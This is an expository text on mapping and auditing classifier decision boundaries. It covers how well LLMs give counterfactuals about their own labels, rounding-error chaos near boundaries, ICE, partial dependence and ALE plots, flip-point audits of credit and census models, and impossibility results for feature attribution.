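A tester who can query every possible input can use the finished map to check what a model reports about its own boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built three tasks small enough to map completely. In the first, the model used a person's age and education to judge whether they earned more than $50,000. In the second, it used a house's floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. In the third, it used a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to judge whether they had heart disease. The prompts named the features and contained no labelled examples. The test compared each model only with itself, so its answers did not have to be true.

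Mayne and colleagues prompted seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and o3, with every combination of features. After each answer, they asked the model for a counterfactual and looked up this revised input on the map. The counterfactual was valid if the model had given it the opposite label.

They also measured how far each valid counterfactual overshot. This excess distance is the distance from the original input to the model's counterfactual minus the distance from the original input to the nearest input with the opposite label. Identifying that nearest input with certainty requires a complete map. To calculate the distance between two inputs, they divided the difference in each feature by that feature's range, then averaged the results. For example, if areas span a range of 9,500 square feet, reducing a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet is a change of 500/9,500, or 0.053,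 and averaging over four features gives a distance of 0.013.

Mayne and colleagues first asked for any counterfactual, and then separately for the smallest change that would flip the answer, with the distance measure explained in the prompt. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Inputs | Valid, any change | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
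| Income | 1,920 | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 1,600 | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 1,936 | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any change that flipped the label, they often made a very large one. Asked to revise a house so that its price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house available 46 per cent of the time. Such a change flips the label but gives almost no information about where the boundary is. When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually stopped short of the boundary. On the income task, the share of these changes that flipped the label (validity) ranged from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 70B to 67 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all three tasks, the models found a nearest counterfactual only 15 per cent of the time.

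Models trained to reason at length could pick the closest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle for the strongest models. In the 30 reasoning records that Mayne and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about what makes houses expensive in general and never tried to predict its own answer. When they told it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates before choosing one, validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

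Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the boundary moves from one query to the next, which would make it impossible for a model to describe. They had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, with different introductions, structures and orders of the two choices, and ran Llama 3.3 70B on them at a temperature of 1. The labels changed only in a narrow band along the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 versions. This rules out an unstable boundary as the main cause of the invalid counterfactuals for this model and task, the only ones tested.

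The same check is useful for any scan of a language model, because a flip point found with one wording is precise only for that wording. Repeating the sweep with several other wordings shows how much the flip point varies, and there is little reason to report it more precisely than that.

A tester who wants the nearest counterfactual is better off searching for it than asking the model to provide it. On the income task, trying every value of each feature while holding the other fixed takes 102 queries, and trying all other possible inputs takes 1,919.

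### Later work on self-explanations

Larger models may be better at this in ordinary text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own labels would flip. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results.

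Here too, there was a trade-off between keeping edits small and flipping the label. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but fewer of them flipped the label. The researchers could measure the size of each edit but could not determine whether a smaller one would have worked, because nobody can list every possible film review.

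Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation. Researchers have since tried training models on similar tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports large improvements after training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's explanations followed changes in its behaviour even though the answers used to train those explanations stayed the same. The failures of 2025 may therefore come from how those models were trained rather than from a permanent limit.

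### Why some maps are tidier

On the income task, Llama 3.3 70B gave stable labels everywhere except close to the boundary, while the maps of Zhao and colleagues were fragmented. The number of points can't explain the difference, since 1,920 is not much lower than 2,500.

Meaningful features are a likely reason. A model's training data includes a great deal about age, education and pay, so the model can label a 45-year-old with a doctorate without any examples. Nothing in that data links the pair "64 24" to "Bar", so the model has to work out the rule from the prompt. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) found that four language models were substantially less accurate on tables about diabetes and spam when the feature names and task description were removed. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because an inaccurate classifier can still have a smooth boundary.

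Other differences may also help explain the fragmented maps. The open models that Zhao and colleagues mapped were much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and used only 8-bit weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's map was fragmented too. Names aren't essential for an orderly map, since Garnelo and Czarnecki got orderly maps from bare numbers, though with the help of majority votes. Rerunning the income task without the names, on the same model and one query at a time, would separate these causes.

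### Where bisection stops being meaningful

Bisection stops working at a small enough scale because rounding errors grow as they pass through a network's layers. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined how these errors affect the boundary between two possible next tokens.

The researchers changed the embedding, the list of numbers a model converts text into before processing it, rather than numbers in the prompt itself. Starting from the prompt "The capital of France is", they adjusted the embedding until the model's two top-ranked next tokens were almost tied. They then moved it in two directions by up to 10⁻⁸, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token ranked first at each point.

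In this grid of about 40,000 points, 15 to 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points had different winners. The grid contained between 779 and 866 separate regions, depending on the directions chosen. A straight boundary would divide it into two regions, and at most about 0.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs would have different winners.

Islam and colleagues distinguish three scales of change. The smallest changes, below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in this test, disappear in rounding and leave the output unchanged. Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that outweigh the effect of the change. With much larger changes, the real effect dominates and the model behaves regularly again. These results are for standard 32-bit numbers. The irregular behaviour begins at larger changes with the coarser 16-bit format common in language models, and at smaller ones with 64-bit numbers. Neither format removes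 it.

Within the irregular range, bisection still returns a flip point to as many decimal places as the tester wants, but that point is only one of hundreds. The tester can estimate roughly when to stop. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by up to e, and this difference changes by s per unit of the feature, the label is unreliable within about e/s on either side of the boundary. If e is 0.001 and s is 2, the unreliable band is about 0.001 wide. Seven bisections shrink an interval of 0.1 to 0.0008, which is narrower than this band, so further bisections would only measure rounding noise.

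Typing numbers into a prompt never produces changes as small as those Islam and colleagues made, because a new digit usually means a new token, which changes the embedding much more. Rounding can still determine the label of an input that lies almost exactly on the boundary, so the same prompt may get different labels on different hardware.

Writing the feature as text puts a coarser limit on bisection. An age in whole years can't be bisected below one year. The decimals 0.4166 and 0.4167 are nearly equal, but they are different strings of tokens, so the model may classify them differently. Before relying on a bisection, a tester can query a few dozen values around the point where the label changes, spaced at the intended tolerance. If the labels alternate, the tolerance is too fine.

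Averaging can reduce some of this noise. Islam and colleagues estimated how strongly a model's internal output responds to a tiny change. Their first estimate was above 900, although the true maximum was 615. Averaging over ten runs with small random changes lowered the estimate to about 600. This method requires access to the embedding and the internal output, which a tester who sees only hard labels doesn't have.

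### Boundaries for free text

All these scans force the model to choose from a short list of labels. Language models usually write freely, and then every possible output is in effect its own class. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Decision Potential Surface* that a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens has about 10^169,790 such classes.

The boundary here is the set of prompts for which the two most likely outputs are equally likely. The squared difference between the natural logarithms of these two probabilities measures how close a prompt is to the boundary. If both probabilities are 0.3, the result is 0 and the prompt is on the boundary. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the result is about 1.2.

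Nobody can compare every output, so Liang and colleagues sample outputs for each prompt and use the two most likely. They prove limits on the resulting error, which shrink as the sample grows. In their tests with 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 about 90 per cent of the time, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. An error of 64 is still large for locating a boundary, because at an exact tie it would make one output look about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

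The sampling temperature causes more trouble here than with one-token labels. Liang and colleagues argue that changing it does not move the boundary, which is true if it acts on the probabilities of whole outputs. Models normally apply it to one token at a time, however, and this can change which output is most likely. Suppose an output starts with A 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, and with B 40 per cent of the time, always followed by the same ending. At a temperature of 1, the B output is the most likely, at 40 per cent against 30 per cent for each A output. Near a temperature of 0, the model almost always starts with A, so each A output has a probability of nearly 50 per cent.

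Even with a boundary defined, a prompt has no fixed set of features to sweep. Replacing one word with another is like changing a categorical feature with tens of thousands of values, so a tester can't find the boundary by bisection. Inserting a word also shifts the position of every word after it. Liang and colleagues draw their maps by placing prompts on a plane and interpolating between them, so the colours between prompts are estimates for points that correspond to no actual text.

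Zhao and colleagues had dealt with the lack of axes differently, by reducing sentences from six language tasks to points on a plane and giving the model the coordinates as numbers. These maps were also fragmented, but the model was given only the coordinates to label, not the sentences.

"Yes" and "Yes, it is" count as different free-text outputs, so a prompt can cross the boundary without changing the answer's meaning. A tester can avoid this by using a fixed rule to sort the answers into a few categories, such as agreeing to a request or refusing it. The model and the rule together then form an ordinary classifier, and the tester can sweep any number in the prompt, such as a dose, an age or a sum of money, as before.

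## Scans used to audit decisions about people

Classifiers also inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. A sweep can show the person affected what would have changed the result. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* gives an invented example in which a 40-year-old unemployed man with two prior arrests gets the label "no bail". Sweeping his age flips the label at 54, and sweeping his arrests flips it at zero. Giving him a job or removing only one arrest doesn't change the label. The label would also flip if he were 45 and had one prior arrest, but neither sweep finds this combination.

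### Individual and average curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots a model's output as one feature in a person's record changes and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves mainly for models that output a number, such as a price or a probability. If a model returns only a label of 0 or 1, the curve jumps between those values wherever the label changes.

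A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves over everyone in a dataset. With hard labels, its height at age 40 is the share of people who would get label 1 if everyone were 40 and nothing else about them changed. If each person's label can flip only once as age increases, from 0 to 1, a rise in the plot from 30 to 45 per cent between ages 35 and 40 means that 15 per cent of people have a flip point in that range.

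Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose a loan model gives four applicants these labels when a tester changes only their age, with 1 meaning approval:

| Applicant | Age 30 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence plot is flat, although changing age flips the label for all four applicants. A model that ignored age and always approved the same two people would produce an identical plot.

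Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern in data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They trained a model on 156 patients to predict symptom severity after 15 weeks. Its features were the treatment, either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and 37 facts about the patient. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the individual curves crossed. Switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted score by up to three points in either direction, a clinically significant amount. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

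Crossing curves could come from noise in such a small dataset. To check, the researchers fitted a version of the model in which treatment had the same effect on everyone and used it to generate 19 artificial datasets. They trained the original kind of model on each one and hid the real plot among the 19 new ones. The real plot was easy to pick out, though a random guess would find it only one time in 20. Unlike the curves alone, this test provides evidence that the effect of treatment varies between patients.

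They also trained a model to recognise diabetes in 332 Pima Indians from seven features. On average, the predicted risk rose with upper-arm skin thickness, but for many people it stayed flat. The steepest rises were mainly for younger people, whose real measurements did not extend that high. In that part of their curves, the model was extrapolating to inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Impossible combinations

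The main objection to sweeps in audits is that features depend on one another, so a sweep can describe people who cannot exist. For example, lowering a 50-year-old's age to 24 while keeping 28 years of employment describes someone who started work four years before birth. The training data contains no such people, so the model's label depends on how its learning method extrapolates.

Averages over many people include many of these unrealistic combinations of features. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, a test of how much pregnancy matters would query the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They examined partial dependence plots, ICE curves and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so that each record receives another record's value, and measures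 how much the model's errors increase.

The main experiment used data simulated from a formula with ten features, so the importance of each was known. The first five had equal weight. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with 20 per cent more weight. The ranking for linear models was still correct, because a straight-line relationship continues unchanged into regions without data.

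In a smaller experiment, the output depended only on x1, but x2 was closely correlated with x1, so nearly all the training points lay along the diagonal of a square. Among those points, a random forest's output correctly depended only on x1. In the empty corners, it wrongly depended on x2 as well, because some trees carried over values from one end of the diagonal and some from the other. The predictions of neural networks trained on different samples from the same formula also differed most in those corners.

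If a tester added a threshold to turn this forest into a classifier, the decision boundary would be almost straight among the data and would bend in the corners. Varying x2 alone could then change the predicted class, even though x2 has no effect in the formula that produced the data.

Replacing some of a record's features with values from other records can produce extreme predictions. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) examines three models of house prices in Boston. One was a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features. It predicted a price of $6,000 for a home worth $8,800. When the researchers replaced some of the home's features in this way, as a popular explanation method does, one prediction fell to about −$1 million. This regression was the most accurate of the three models on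 test data, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. The random forest was much less affected.

### Accumulated local effects

One remedy is to move each person only a short distance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, which works as follows for age:

1. Divide the range of ages into short intervals.
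2. For each interval, take only the people whose real age falls within it.
3. Query the model with each person's age set to the top of the interval and then to the bottom, keeping their other features fixed, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
5. Add the averages from the youngest interval upwards to draw a curve.

The method never pairs an age of 24 with a 50-year-old's work history. It also needs only 2,000 queries for 1,000 people, regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence plot evaluated at 50 ages needs 50,000.

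ALE compares the model's output for each person with its output for a slightly older or younger version of the same person. Comparing average outputs for people of different real ages would be simpler and would also avoid impossible people, but older people have usually worked for longer, so it would attribute the effect of longer employment to age.

Suppose a loan model refuses everyone under 25 and approves everyone else who has at least ten years of employment. The dataset contains four people, aged 24, 34, 44 and 54, with 2, 12, 22 and 32 years of employment. Using ten-year intervals from 20 to 60, the three methods give these results:

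| Age | Approved if all four were this age (partial dependence) | Approved among people really this age | Accumulated local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 34 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 44 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 54 | 75% | 100% | 0 |

The ALE curve is flat because nobody's label changes within their own interval. The 24-year-old would also be refused at 30, for lack of experience. The partial dependence plot jumps at 25 because it includes three experienced workers whose ages the tester has lowered to 24.

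ALE is still an average, so flips in opposite directions within an interval cancel out, as they did for the four loan applicants. The result can also depend on the choice of intervals. Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from the ALE design and tested them on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula. One gave values far from the correct ones, which they attribute to remaining extrapolation. The other scored the two correlated features as if they were independent.

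### When an unlikely input is worth testing

An auditor may want to know what a model does with inputs that its training data lacks. The loan model above contains an explicit age limit, which might be illegal. A sweep finds the limit immediately, while the ALE curve doesn't show it. The limit affected nobody in the dataset, but it would affect a 24-year-old who had worked in a family business since age 14. The model will also label real applications that contain typing errors or false statements.

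The objection is therefore strongest against conclusions about the world, rather than about the model. Queries on either side of the flip are enough to show that, with 12 years of employment, this model's label flips at age 25. Concluding that younger applicants lose loans because of their age also requires evidence that applicants like those in the queries exist. No number of queries to the model can establish that older people are more likely to repay, because that is a claim about borrowers.

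Some alternatives to sweeps also change the question. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing a feature, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy falls. If two features carry nearly the same information, removing either one barely reduces accuracy, because the new model can use the other. That is useful to someone studying the data, but the frozen model under audit may rely heavily on just one of them. Hooker and Mentch also suggest replacing a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the rest of the record. This keeps the model frozen, but the tester has to estimate which values are plausible, which is difficult with many features.

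As a compromise, an auditor can run the full sweep and mark the part that resembles real data. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the person's actual value, so readers can see where real people with similar features fall. If the decision flips outside the marked part, the auditor can report this as a fact about the model without suggesting that it affects anyone in the dataset.

### Constrained flip points

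A sweep changes one feature, while the search for the closest flip point can change all of them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's 2020 paper, *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, also covers constrained flip points, each of which is the nearest point on the boundary that can be reached by changing only a chosen set of features. If that set has one feature, the constrained flip point is the nearest flip in an ordinary sweep. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained their neural networks on three public datasets, so their findings concern those networks and not any lender's system.

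The first dataset contained 10,459 credit records, each labelled "good" or "bad" risk, from a challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The network used 20 features and classified 72.9 per cent of test cases correctly. It labelled the first person in the dataset a bad risk, and no change to a single feature could flip that label. Changing two features could flip it for 29 of the 190 possible pairs. The closest flip point differed from the person's record in five features. One of the differences moved the latest missed payment from two months ago to the present, although a more recent missed payment would normally suggest a higher risk.

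The FICO records also showed how correlated features can affect an audit. The auditors had removed three features because most of their information was already contained in the others. In a network trained with all 23 features, those three were the most influential individual features in flipping decisions, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower than without them.

The second dataset covered 30,000 credit card customers, and the network predicted whether each would miss the next payment. It was right for 81.8 per cent of test cases. For the first customer, a 24-year-old woman whom it expected to default, four features could each flip the label alone:

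| Feature | Actual value | Value that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | $20,000 | $118,040 |
| Payment two months earlier | $689 | $24,750 |
| Current bill | $3,913 | −$2,310,000 |
| Education | University | "Other" |

The result exposes a fault, even though no customer has a credit card bill of minus $2.3 million. A customer who owes nothing can't default, so the label should flip by the time the bill reaches zero. The training data had no examples from which the network could learn this. Its accuracy did not reveal the problem, but the auditors concluded that the network needed improvement before anyone used it.

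They also tested whether flip points could reduce a bias. They removed 70 per cent of the younger customers from the training data, which made age the third most influential feature in flipping decisions. They then found people for whom being older would help avoid a prediction of default, or being younger would cause one. They added the closest flip point for each of these people to the training data, gave it that person's original label, and retrained the network. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy barely changed. The lower rank means age contributes less to flips, but it doesn't show that customers of different ages get equal treatment.

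The third dataset was the census data on incomes above and below $50,000. One test case was a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade and worked as a machine operator. The network gave the lower income class a score of 0.9989. Changing only his race moved that score by at most 0.0007, so an auditor who varied race alone would have found the same predicted class every time.

A search that held his education fixed gave a different result. The closest flip point had an age of 41.9 and a working week of 44.3 hours. When the auditors changed his race to Asian and repeated the search, the closest flip point had an age of 32.4 and a working week of 42.4 hours. Both points also required the same changes to his occupation and family circumstances. Race therefore affected his distance from the boundary, even though changing it alone couldn't move him across. The difference almost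 disappeared when the search could also change his education. The result covers only one person and one way of measuring distance.

Group results can reveal patterns that a single case can't. Among people in the census data who were born in Mexico, the closest flip point changed sex to male for 40 per cent of the women, but to female for fewer than 1 per cent of the men. Part of this difference may reflect the data, since 99 per cent of the women in this group were in the lower income class. The difference still shows that the network used sex, or features closely tied to it, to separate the two income classes.

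### Suggested changes for patients

A flip point for a medical model can look like advice. Sin and Toutounchian applied their method, which bisects between people with opposite labels, to a heart disease dataset with more than 500 records and 13 features, including cholesterol and maximum heart rate. For each of 100 people, the program searched for a nearby boundary point and suggested changes in that direction, within its 20 per cent limit on each continuous feature.

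For one type of classifier, the program's suggestions were still an average distance of 18.4 from the nearest boundary point it had found, compared with between 20.2 and 26.7 for suggestions from three competing methods. This comparison favours the program, because it chooses the suggestion that minimises this distance. An average above zero also means that at least some suggestions did not reach any known boundary point, so they may not flip the model's label.

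In future work, Sin and Toutounchian hope to combine the method with a language model that would turn the suggested changes into treatment options. Their experiments measured distances to a decision boundary rather than patients' health.

The fact that a suggested change flips the label is not evidence that making the change would help the patient. The model learned which measurements tend to accompany heart disease, and some of them are consequences of the disease. Suppose the label flips when a patient's maximum heart rate during exercise rises from 130 to 150. This feature is useful for diagnosis because a diseased heart often can't beat as fast. But a drug that raised the heart rate would change the label without widening the patient's narrowed arteries.

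The sweep also holds every other feature fixed, which a treatment would not do. A patient who loses weight may also have lower blood pressure and cholesterol, while a drug that lowers cholesterol may have side effects that the dataset doesn't record. Sin and Toutounchian acknowledge that it is difficult to work out the real causes from a dataset with many features, and they study changes in the model's prediction instead. To learn whether a treatment helps, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, preferably in a trial.

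### Attribution scores and direct queries

Many audits use feature attribution instead of sweeps. An attribution method gives each feature a number that represents its contribution to one prediction. Two popular methods are SHAP, which averages the effect of replacing features with values from other records, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference input. People often take a positive number to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and zero to mean that the feature makes no difference.

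Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither reading is safe. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the attributions for a person add up to the difference between that person's score and the average score over a reference population. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

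An example with one feature shows the difficulty. The feature runs from 0 to 1, the reference population is spread evenly over that range, and the person's value is 0.5. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the person's score minus the average score. Three models then receive the same attribution:

| Score | Person's score | Average score | Attribution | Flip in a sweep, if approval needs a score above 0.6 |
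|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | at 0.6, when x rises |
| 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | at 0.4, when x falls |
| always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The person should raise x under the first model and lower it under the second, but has no reason to change it under the third. An auditor can distinguish these cases with a sweep, but not with the attribution.

The general theorem is that, for any behaviour near a person and any attribution value, some model has both. It requires a class of models that includes certain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. As a result, no rule for reading the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule detects sensitivity to a feature at least 80 per cent of the time for every sensitive model, it also raises a false alarm at least 80 per cent of the time, or very nearly, for some insensitive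 models.

This is a worst-case result. Attributions can still be informative when the possible models are simpler, such as linear models, for which they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

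The researchers used short sweeps to find the correct answers for this experiment. They made 20 copies of each input, changed one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. An auditor who can query the model can run the same kind of sweep instead of inferring the answer from an attribution.

They also calculated how many queries are enough to detect a change in a score, given a limit L on how fast it can change. If the score departs from its starting value by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, n random queries along the feature will detect this with probability

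1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

The formula works because the score's rate of change is limited, so it can rise by ε and fall back only over some minimum distance. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of landing where the score has changed, so five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting the change. If ten features can change together, the same method takes roughly 20,000 queries.

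*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being many models that predict about equally well. One may depend on income and another on savings, so a ranking that is faithful to the first may be wrong for the second. A sweep of a frozen model avoids this conflict because it describes only that model.
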